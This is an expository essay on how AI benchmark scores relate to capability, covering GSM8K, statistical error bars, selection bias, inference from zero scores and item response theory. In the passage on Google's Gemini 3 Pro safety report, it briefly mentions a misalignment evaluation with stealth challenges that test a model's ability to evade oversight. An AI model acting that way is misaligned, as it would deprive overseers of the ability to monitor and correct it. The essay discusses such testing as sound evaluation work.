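# AI benchmarks as finite samples of capability

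## From test items to a claim about capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Each question or task is called an item and is scored separately. Evaluators run a system on every item, average the scores and list the result, usually a percentage, in a table with those of other systems. Some benchmarks have 30 items and others have thousands. Companies cite the results when they release a model, and researchers rely on them to judge whether a new method works.

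Benchmark items matter mostly as evidence of a capability, which is what a system can do across a whole range of tasks and difficulties, including tasks nobody has tested. Testing a system on every input it might meet is impossible. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), benchmarks approximate that test with a sufficiently representative set of examples. Many disputes about benchmarks are about whether the examples are representative enough, and what they represent.

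### GSM8K, from word problems to a headline

GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, shows how a list of test items turns into a public claim. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues observed that language models matched people on many tasks but struggled with multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so they used word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic as a stand-in. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, reproduces a typical one: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many does she sell altogether? The answer is 72.

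Contractors wrote the problems. They could start from, change or ignore seed questions generated by the language model GPT-3. They were told not to reuse settings or templates. Other workers then solved each problem from scratch, and the team fixed or discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. About 7,500 problems went into the training set and 1,000 into the test set.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to illustrate how a phenomenon, a task and a metric are linked. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Errors can enter at each link. As Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged, a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. It still earns the point because the scoring rule checks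 only the final answer.

OpenAI announced that its system had scored 55% on problems where "a small sample of 9-12 year olds" had scored 60%, and described this as solving about 90% as many problems as real children. In the same announcement, it presented grade-school maths as a testbed for abilities needed in "more general AI". TechRadar went further with the title *Artificial intelligence can now complete your kid's mathematics homework*, although the system had got 45% of the problems wrong and homework includes much more than word problems. Three years later, Anthropic listed GSM8K as "basic mathematics" among several benchmarks in its announcement of the Claude 3 models, which AIwire (2024) carried. In the next sentence, it credited the largest model with "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks".

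Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing the test's makers say it measures. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which display a message to fast players that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The recorded time may be accurate, but sudoku speed is poor evidence about who is smarter. A benchmark can also support one claim better than another. According to the 2025 review, GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but its validity as a measure of "logical reasoning" is less clear, partly because the problems also require reading comprehension and a wrong answer may come from a misread sentence.

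### Why capability is treated as a continuum

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that "mathematical reasoning" covers everything from a single addition to graduate-level problems. That range has no natural breaks. Adding a clause turns a three-step word problem into a four-step one, and larger numbers or an irrelevant detail make it slightly harder still.

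*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places the items of each of 25 benchmarks, not including GSM8K, on a line of difficulty from 0 to 1. Each item's position is estimated from which models solved it and how strong those models were. The items leave gaps along the line. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a 30-problem American competition exam that developers often use to monitor training, the widest gap takes up about 18% of the line and the five widest together take up half. A benchmark with more items can still have wide gaps. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, has one nearly as wide as AIME's widest. If a model improves only within a gap, its score may not change, however many times the test is rerun.

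The stretches are apparently empty because the benchmark writers hadn't written tasks of that difficulty, not because no such tasks exist. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items from eight benchmarks to match chosen difficulties inside the widest gaps, and the selected items landed within 0.005 of the target on average.

Placing tasks on a single line of difficulty is still a simplification, because tasks also differ in kind, and kinds have no natural order. Bean and colleagues note that AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's results on those problems would not predict its results on the same problems with large, awkward numbers. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), benchmark designers also prefer items with clear, checkable answers, which leaves tasks without such answers thinly covered at every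 level of difficulty.

### Three claims from one score

Interpreting a score on the 1,000 test problems of GSM8K involves two larger collections. The item universe contains all the items that the same construction process could have produced. For GSM8K, these are all the problems that those contractors might have written under those instructions and that would have passed the checks. The target domain contains all the tasks that a claim about a capability covers, weighted by how much each matters to the claim, so it changes with the claim. OpenAI wrote about multi-step reasoning and TechRadar about homework, so they applied the same 55% to two different target domains.

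One score can support three claims of different scope. The narrowest is about benchmark accuracy, a system's expected success rate on exactly these items. (The rate is "expected" because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt.) A claim about generalized accuracy covers the whole item universe, including new problems made in the same way. A claim about the target success rate covers the whole target domain. Readers often have to guess which claim a report is making. The US standards agency NIST has warned that evaluators may not even clarify whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

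The wider claims are harder to defend. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give sufficient conditions for each step from test items to ability. Generalizing from the test items to others from the same source relies on ordinary statistics: the model must not have learned from the test items, the items must be independent draws from that source, and there must be enough of them. Generalizing to other benchmarks of the same ability also requires performance to hold up when the problems, the data and the scoring rule change. A claim about the ability itself needs a largely conceptual argument that the problems capture what is essential to it, that the data cover its range, and that the scoring rule tracks success.

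ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a system's five guesses. If the photograph shows a miniature schnauzer, a system that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks. A system that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, even if the dog is sitting in a street and every guess is reasonable. Adding a million photographs would measure the score under this rule very precisely, but it wouldn't fix the rule. A score can therefore differ from the target success rate partly because of which items happened to be drawn and partly because of how people chose and scored them.

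### Five misreadings

A model can score above 90% on a benchmark and still fail nearly every item of some narrow type. By early 2025 the leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and the common view was that faulty items accounted for the rest. To check this, Vendrow and colleagues took 300 of the problems, inspected every one that at least one of several models had got wrong, and removed 26 as badly written. (They report an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but 26 in 300 is nearer 9%, and the original team had estimated under 2%.) They cleaned fifteen older benchmarks in this way, and on most of them bad items explained more than half of the failures. Yet on most of the cleaned sets, no model scored 100%. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Those models are old now, and newer ones may not fail in this particular way.

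The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low score that a model lacks the capability. Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their smaller models to write out its working, and it scored 20.6% on GSM8K. The same starting model scored 5.2% when trained to answer directly. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated what that model could learn to do. Agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, face additional obstacles that have little to do with the capability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists policy refusals, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and infrastructure failures.

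Small score differences are also hard to interpret. One percentage point on GSM8K is ten problems. If 5% of the items are faulty, that is fifty problems, and two equally capable systems could score a point apart on those alone. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests that would help a reader tell such a gap from noise.

Equal scores don't establish equal capability either, because a benchmark full of easy items will show a tie between models that differ only on hard ones. In a 40-task example from *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), pass-or-fail scoring against the median human put the models in a single group. Scoring the same runs by the quality of each result split the models into three groups, at least two of which remained in nearly every resampling of the tasks.

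Finally, people mistake a solved benchmark for a solved field. Vendrow and colleagues describe a regular life cycle in which a benchmark appears when models score below 50%, scores climb and level off around 90–95%, and researchers move on to something harder. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning the best systems solve nearly all its items and their scores no longer distinguish them. GSM8K became saturated, and some developers stopped reporting it. Saturation describes performance on a benchmark's items, but announcements tend to draw broader conclusions from it. In 2021 Microsoft said that its DeBERTa model passing the human score on SuperGLUE "marks an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE consisted of eight English-language tasks, four of them question answering.

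*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) finds the same overgeneralization in programming, where people cite SWE-bench, a test of resolving reported issues in software projects, as evidence of general coding ability. First, a model's developers generalize from the score to a capability, and then the wider public amplifies their claim. The 55% score on GSM8K had gone through both stages by the time it appeared in a headline about homework.

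### Can a finite dataset stand for general ability?

The best-known case against such readings, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), predates most benchmarks now in use. In it, Raji, Bender and colleagues describe a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He passes through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, opens a last door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. They argue that benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" fail in the same way as the museum because they are "inherently specific, finite and contextual".

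Raji and colleagues' evidence is mostly about how the contents of benchmarks were chosen. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, started with 30 tasks proposed in an informal survey of colleagues, many of which were dropped for practical reasons such as licensing. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, an English word database built for another purpose. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues contrast this with the shared competitions that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored from the 1980s. Teams in those competitions worked on a narrow job such as speech recognition, so one could check whether the test resembled the job. "Language understanding" is not a specific job, so a test of it can't be checked this way, even if more tasks are added.

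They write, "We do not deny the utility of such benchmarks", but they object to the word "general". They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and close analysis of errors.

Of the three adjectives, "finite" describes the least serious limitation. Pollsters can describe millions of voters from a sample of about a thousand because they know who belongs to the population and can draw from it. "Specific" describes a more serious one, because nobody has a list of the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can sample them fairly. Grade-school word problems come much closer to having such a list, which fits the favourable verdict on GSM8K for that narrower claim.

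*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the critique too far when it calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because nearly half of those in Bean and colleagues' review came with no evidence of validity. Without such evidence, a claim about capability is unsupported, but the score may still carry information. The pollster's defence, however, applies to few current benchmarks, because only 17.1% of those in the review drew even some of their items at random.

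## What random sampling of items would guarantee

If a benchmark's makers drew its items at random from a complete list of tasks in the target domain, the score would on average equal the score on the full list, and a simple formula would give the likely error, as in an opinion poll. Few benchmarks come close to this, but the error bars that evaluators report with scores usually assume a random draw from some larger collection, which is often not the one the reader has in mind.

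The gap between an observed score and the target success rate is a sum of three parts:

observed score − target success rate = run-to-run error + item-sampling error + selection bias

Run-to-run error is the observed score minus benchmark accuracy, and it comes from variation between attempts. Item-sampling error is benchmark accuracy minus generalized accuracy, and it depends on which items happened to be included. Selection bias is generalized accuracy minus the target success rate, and it arises when the process that produces the items over-represents some kinds of task. The three errors add up exactly to the observed score minus the target success rate, because benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy cancel out.

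Suppose a system scores 43% on a benchmark. It would average 42% over endless reruns of the same items, 40% over all the items the same construction process could produce, and 60% over the target domain. Its score is 17 points too low because a lucky run added one point, lucky items added two, and the construction process's selection of harder items subtracted 20.

These guarantees assume that the scoring is accurate. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that when a language model grades the answers and scores some systems more leniently than others, only more judges, not more items, can reduce the resulting error.

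### What reruns and extra items can shrink

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the supposition that a benchmark's questions are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, which is the item universe under another name. The variance of a score (the square of its typical error) is then

(V + R/K) / n

where n is the number of items and K the number of times the system answers each one. V measures how much the system's chance of success varies from item to item. R measures how much its answers to a single item vary from attempt to attempt. Extra attempts shrink only R/K, the run-to-run part. Extra items shrink both parts, since n divides the whole expression. Selection bias doesn't appear at all, because the formula describes how scores scatter around generalized accuracy, and it would look the same if generalized accuracy were 20 points away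 from the target success rate.

In Miller's example, the system's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per item, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. On a benchmark of 198 items, the typical error is 3.6 points with one attempt per item and approaches 2.1 points as the number of attempts grows.

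On multiple-choice questions that a model answers without writing out its reasoning, evaluators can do better still by reading off the probability the model assigns to the right option, which removes run-to-run error in one step. Miller advises against trying to reduce this error by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Suppose the model's chances of being right on a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so every item becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. R falls to zero, but V triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the test can no longer reduce the error. In another of Miller's examples, the expected score also changes, from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator ends up measuring a different system.

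### These items or others like them

Whether item-sampling error matters depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the driving theory test as a case where it doesn't matter, because the authorities publish the questions and the learner has to know exactly those.

The terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They built their analysis on the distinction between the two. They tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. They also ran simulations, where the true accuracy is known, so estimates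 can be checked against it.

On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang gives an example of how this can happen. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each model repeats its own answers on every run. B will therefore always score higher on those 100 questions. But a fresh set of 100 would typically change either score by about five questions, so a two-question lead is little evidence that B is better on the larger pool the questions were drawn from.

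Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy therefore need different error bars. The usual calculation treats differences between items as noise. According to NIST's summary, the resulting error bars are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's items are fixed and differences between them add no uncertainty.

Keller and colleagues prefer the generalized linear mixed model, which statisticians in other fields have long used. The model assigns each system a capability and each item a difficulty, and uses the two to calculate the probability of a correct answer, much as item response theory does. It treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution, estimates that distribution from all the systems' answers, and averages a system's probability of success over the whole distribution, including difficulties that no item in the benchmark has.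 For generalized accuracy, this gave about the same estimates as plain averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and they may be too narrow if the real difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution.

The same models separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A set of the tested systems averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are logically valid). The systems were more consistent on each question in the table task than in the fallacy task, but their success varied more from question to question. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore lean towards new questions for the tables and repeated attempts for the fallacies, a difference that can't be seen from the average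 scores.

On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. A benchmark maker who uses such labels to sample a balance of easy and hard questions may therefore end up with a set that isn't balanced for the models being tested.

None of this reaches beyond the item universe. A mixed model with perfect data would still inherit whatever slant the construction process had.

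### Error bars for one score and for two

If a system answers each item once and every answer is right or wrong, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the n items it got right. The standard error is the typical size of run-to-run and item-sampling error together. A score of 85% on 198 items has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 80% to 90%. Reducing the standard error to one point at the same score would take 1,275 items.

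Most readers want to compare two systems. If each had taken its own random set of 198 items and scored near 85%, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, and a gap would have to exceed seven points to count as significant. Evaluators can reduce this error by giving both systems the same items and subtracting their results item by item. A hard item tends to lower both scores, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference without adding items if the two systems' item scores are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.5.

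Once pairing has removed the effect of shared item difficulty, most of the remaining error is often run-to-run. Wang, at Meta, measured this across many benchmarks and more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the item-sampling part of the standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run part. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench, it was about a sixth of the run-to-run part. On the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this to about eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

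Miller also calculates how many items a test needs to detect a given difference between two systems. Detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes about 969 independent items, assuming that the item-by-item differences between the systems have a variance of 1/9 and that there is no run-to-run error. With 198 items and one attempt at each, the smallest difference a test could detect that reliably is 13.2 points. With ten attempts at each, it falls to 7.5 points.

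The naive standard error assumes that questions are independent. The 9,622 questions in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, concern only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. Miller's correction compares every pair of questions in the same cluster, which in DROP means the same passage. It enlarges the standard error if their results tend to deviate from the average in the same direction, and changes nothing if they are unrelated. With real results from Anthropic's models on DROP, the correction more than tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only about 10%.

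Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how far this can change a verdict. Dreadnought leads by about three points on both HumanEval and MGSM, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH. Only Galleon's lead is significant, although a reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought. MATH has 5,000 questions, whereas HumanEval has 164, too few to make Dreadnought's lead significant. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Dreadnought's lead there is significant by the naive standard errors, but not once they are adjusted for this clustering.

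### When the benchmark is small

These intervals rest on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items often have too few draws for this to hold. Such benchmarks are becoming more common because good items are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. FrontierMath has around 300 research-level maths problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems.

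The standard error formula fails most clearly for scores at or near 0% or 100%. If a system solves all 30 of a year's AIME problems (two exams of 15), its standard error is √(1 × 0/30) = 0, so the interval has no width and the formula implies complete certainty. If the score is just below 100%, the interval can extend past 100%.

To test less extreme cases, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, for systems whose true accuracy they had fixed in advance. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators make by repeatedly resampling their results, also fell short of 95%, as did intervals with Miller's cluster correction when there was little data.

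Their alternative is Bayesian and starts by treating every true accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s right answers and f wrong ones, the probability of each possible accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For the perfect AIME score of 30 out of 30, this gives a sensible interval of about 89% to 99.9%. The method extends to clusters and paired comparisons, and it can give the probability that one model is better than another. For a single score, a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works about as well.

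For a score of 85% on 198 items, Wilson's interval runs from about 79% to 89% and the standard one from 80% to 90%, a difference too small to justify changing a decision. But for a set of 30 problems, or for scores near 0% or 100%, the standard interval is misleading. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cutoff, because the number of items that is large enough varies with the situation. Their method corrects the shape and width of the interval, but it doesn't correct for a biased selection of items, because it still assumes that the items, or the clusters, are independent draws from the universe of interest.

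### The error that more items cannot shrink

Survey statisticians worked out the size of this third error long before language models. The derivation takes a few lines. Give every task in the target domain two numbers: w, its chance of being included in the benchmark, and p, the system's chance of solving it. The target success rate is the average of p over the domain, E[p]. (If some tasks matter more to the claim, the average counts them more heavily.) A task with twice the chance of inclusion turns up twice as often, so generalized accuracy is the average of p weighted by w, or E[wp]/E[w]. Subtracting one from the other gives

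selection bias = E[wp]/E[w] − E[p] = (E[wp] − E[w]E[p]) / E[w] = Cov(w, p) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if the process favours tasks that the system tends to solve, negative if it favours tasks that the system tends to fail, and zero if w and p are unrelated. The formula does not include the number of items. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the same formula for people who choose whether to fill in an online questionnaire.

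If tasks are drawn at random, each with the same chance of inclusion, w doesn't vary, so the covariance in the formula is zero for every system, including systems that nobody has built yet. Without random sampling, a benchmark may happen to measure one model accurately but understate the ability of the next.

Bethlehem explains that surveys can correct for unequal chances of selection by weighting, provided every member of the population has a known chance above zero. Benchmark makers seldom know these chances, and for many tasks the chance is zero.

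Suppose half the tasks in a target domain are easy and half are hard, and system A solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so its target success rate is 60%. The benchmark's makers keep every hard item they find but only one easy item in five. If w is the probability of keeping an item and p is the system's success rate on it, then E[w] is 0.6, E[wp] is 0.24, and the covariance of w and p is 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.6, or −0.12. Dividing by E[w] gives a bias of −20 percentage points, so the score tends to 40%.

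With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the 95% interval runs from 37% to 43%. The true rate lies 13 standard errors from the estimate. With only 20 items, the interval would have run from about 19% to 61%, just wide enough to include the true rate. The larger benchmark's error bar is more misleading because it is narrower. Meng (2018) named this the big data paradox in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*.

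It would be comforting if the bias at least cancelled when two systems take the same test. It cancels only if selection hurts both equally. Here is system A beside a system B that is weaker on easy tasks and stronger on hard ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks (half the domain, a sixth of the benchmark) | 90% | 70% |
| Hard tasks (half the domain, five-sixths of the benchmark) | 30% | 45% |
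| Target success rate | 60% | 57.5% |
| Score that the benchmark tends to | 40% | 49% |

Model A is slightly better than model B over the domain, but B leads by nine points on the benchmark. With enough items, B's lead would be statistically significant in a paired comparison with clustered errors and many reruns. B would in fact be better on the universe of items the benchmark samples from, even though A is better over the domain.

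When a population is large, even a very weak correlation between who is included in a sample and what is being measured can make the estimate much less accurate. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the example of the 2016 US presidential election, where answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would have given an estimate of Donald Trump's vote share no more accurate than one from about 400 randomly drawn people who all answered truthfully. By the paper's formula, a correlation of about 0.005 between taking part and supporting Trump is enough to cause this loss of accuracy.

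Elections let survey researchers check their estimates against the true result. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 2006, three polling firms questioned between 1,000 and 2,500 members of volunteer online panels and adjusted the results to resemble the electorate. Statistics Netherlands interviewed 2,600 people drawn at random from the population register. In Bethlehem's comparison, the panel estimates were off by an average of 1.3 to 2 seats per party, while the random sample's were off by 0.36. One panel gave the Socialist Party 32 seats when it won 25. The random sample was interviewed over several weeks before the vote and the panel members answered the day before, so timing should have helped the panels.

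Bethlehem also gives a formula for the largest bias that self-selection could cause. This limit grows as the average chance of inclusion falls. For a Dutch web survey with 170,000 respondents, it was 13 times the limit for a much smaller random survey with a 70% response rate. A benchmark includes a tiny fraction of the tasks in almost any domain of interest, so its limit is far above 100 points and doesn't constrain the bias.

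Stable scores don't show that a benchmark measures the intended capability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs and which passes every check of internal consistency. Its makers scraped the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are those trained on that site. The companion chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, compares such consistency to that of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

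### What a score of zero rules out

A score of zero is still uncertain, though it can look more secure than other scores, especially when the capability is dangerous and people hope the system lacks it. The standard formula doesn't help, because it gives a margin of error of zero. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they haven't yet seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule to them. After n cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

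If a system can solve a share r of the item universe, its chance of failing 60 random items in a row is (1 − r)^60. That chance drops to 5% when r is 4.9%, so 60 failures rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate above about 5%. They don't rule out a rate of 4%, which may be too high for a capability that can do harm even if it rarely succeeds.

The 5% limit applies only to the kinds of task that could have been drawn. If the construction process left out a tenth of the target domain, the model could fail all 60 sampled items and still succeed at everything in that tenth, so the limit on its success rate across the whole domain rises to about 14.5%. If nobody knows how much the process left out, the 60 failures set no limit on the success rate across the whole domain.

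Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains an argument of this kind. Google tests whether new models have reached its "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For cyberattacks, it listed two key results from challenges meant to be hard for an experienced security professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the test, but it did not solve any of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

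Thirteen is too few for the surgeons' rule, but the exact calculation works for any number. Even if the 13 challenges had been random draws, a score of zero would rule out only success rates above about 21%. A model that could complete a fifth of such attacks would still score zero about one time in eighteen. Counting only attacks completed "from start to finish" also leaves out partial progress, which could be useful to an attacker who can do the remaining steps. The results from the two versions, 92% and 0%, show how much the figure depends on which challenges the testers wrote.

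In the example with systems A and B, keeping the hard items made the score too low. A low score makes a model look weaker than it is on a leaderboard, but in a safety assessment it also makes the model look safer than it is. A score of zero on a set of challenges is little evidence about whether the model can carry out easier attacks, which may still be harmful. Gemini 3 Pro's success on the first version suggests that it may have some of the skills those attacks require.

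Google relied on more than the score of zero. It had studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, using experts' estimates of what each stage cost, and it judged the test results by how much a model could reduce those costs. It also allowed a safety margin for the limits of its tests, acknowledged that the model had passed an earlier warning threshold, and kept safeguards in place. The conclusion has to rest mostly on these steps because the 13 failures are not enough to support it.

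On biological and chemical weapons, the same report explicitly assumes that lower scores on multiple-choice questions are an indirect signal that a model is less likely to be able to help an attacker. Google calls the knowledge tested necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a high score is not by itself cause for alarm. A low score is reassuring only if the questions cover the knowledge that attackers lack, and even then a model could have a low average but get the few answers that matter right. Google added open-ended questions, expert red-teaming and early results from a laboratory trial with novices, which at least have different weaknesses. Its evidence on misalignment was weaker. The model solved one of four stealth challenges. If these were random draws, that result would be compatible with a success rate as high as 75%. Google describes that part of the assessment as exploratory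 and sets no explicit criteria there for accepting risk.

### Why the formula leaves the size of the bias open

Calculating selection bias requires w and p for the whole target domain, but a table of benchmark results contains p only for the items in the benchmark. About 167 of the 1,000 items would be easy and 833 hard, and System A would succeed on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. With these same results, the true success rate is 40% if easy tasks make up a sixth of the domain, which would mean the makers sampled fairly. It is 60% if easy tasks make up half the domain, and 84% if they make up nine-tenths. Theory can give the direction of the error for a specified slant, but finding how strong the slant is in real benchmarks takes evidence from outside the score table, about how people chose the items and how the same systems do on tasks that those people didn't choose.

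## Capability as a position on a hidden scale

In survey statistics, a capability is a success rate over a domain, so measuring it requires a list of the tasks in that domain. Educational testers often suppose instead that each test-taker and each item has a position on a scale that nobody can observe directly, and that the distance between the two positions determines the chance of a correct answer. Item response theory is the family of statistical models built on this idea. Because these models account for each item's difficulty, the items don't have to be drawn at random, but the model must correctly describe how ability, difficulty and success are related.

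Developers who report a plain average have also chosen a theory of capability, usually without stating it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace the average to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and every item as equally informative. They want evaluators to state their theory because the same answers can support different conclusions under different theories.

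### Ability minus difficulty

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest item response model in 1960. In it, a system of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A system has an even chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability, a better chance on easier items and a worse one on harder items. Two systems that are one unit apart would score as follows:

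| | Items of difficulty 0 | Items of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System of ability 2 | 88% | 27% |
| System of ability 3 | 95% | 50% |

The extra unit of ability adds 7 points on the first set and 23 on the second, so a percentage point does not represent a fixed amount of capability. A small gain near the top of one benchmark can reflect as much improvement as a large gain in the middle of another. The extra unit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, about 2.7, on every item, from 7.4 to 20 on the easy items and from 0.37 to 1 on the hard ones.

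Many analysts add a second number for each item, its discrimination, which sets how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, uses this version:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A larger a makes the curve steeper and gives the item more weight in the ability estimate. In Rasch's model, two systems that solve the same number of items on the same test get the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. When the model includes discrimination, their estimates can differ. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. The best-fitting ability is about 0.9 for a system that solves only the first item and about −0.9 for a system that solves only the second, although both scored 50%.

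Both versions assume that a single number captures everything about a system that affects its chances of answering an item correctly. They also assume that, once this number is known, success on one item gives no further information about success on another. Reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage, such as DROP, violate the second assumption.

Under the first assumption, the more able system has the better chance on every item, as long as discrimination is positive. No values of θ, a and b can therefore reproduce the earlier example, in which system A did better on easy tasks and system B did better on hard ones. To describe both systems accurately, an item response model has to give each of them more than one ability. The number of abilities needed to describe real score tables has to be determined from evidence.

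### Why a saturated benchmark measures so little

An ability estimate comes from a score, so its error is the error in the score divided by the amount that one unit of ability adds to the score. For n items of equal difficulty, the score has the usual standard error, √(P(1 − P)/n). The slope of Rasch's curve at any point works out at P(1 − P). Dividing the first by the second gives

standard error of ability = 1 / √(nP(1 − P))

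The quantity under the root is the test information. When items differ in difficulty, it is the sum of P(1 − P) over all items. If they also differ in discrimination, a, each item contributes a²P(1 − P) instead. In Rasch's model, an item contributes most, 0.25, when the system has an even chance of solving it, and almost nothing when the result is nearly certain.

A system of ability 5 solves 99.3% of items of difficulty 0. A hundred such items provide only 0.66 units of information about the system, giving a standard error of about 1.2 units of ability. A hundred items of difficulty 5 provide 25 units of information, giving a standard error of 0.2. An evaluator would need nearly 3,800 of the easy items to get the same precision.

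A system of ability 5 gets all hundred easy items right about half the time, and a system of ability 6 does so 78% of the time, so a perfect score does little to tell them apart. After a perfect score, the best-fitting ability is infinite, because raising the estimate always improves the fit a little. The usual error bar on the percentage is misleading here. The standard error of the score is 0.8 points on the easy set and 5 points on the hard one, which makes the saturated benchmark look more precise.

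Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the systems being tested. The same hundred easy items measure a system of ability 0 with a standard error of 0.2, so a benchmark that is useless for comparing the leading models may still work well for small ones. A benchmark that is far too hard also fails to distinguish between systems, because they all score close to zero.

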